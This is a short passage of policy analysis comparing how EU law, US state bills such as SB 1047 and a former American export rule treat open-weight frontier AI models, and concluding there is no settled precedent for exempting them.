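Lawmakers agree least about how to treat the most powerful open models. The EU lifts some duties for open-source developers, but not for models above its systemic-risk threshold. Neither state measure exempted open models, although SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. The American export rule had the broadest exemption, but an agency wrote that rule and a new administration abandoned it before it took full effect. Anyone turning one of the campaign plans into law would find precedents for exempting small models and old copies, but no settled precedent for exempting a frontier model because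 its weights are public.
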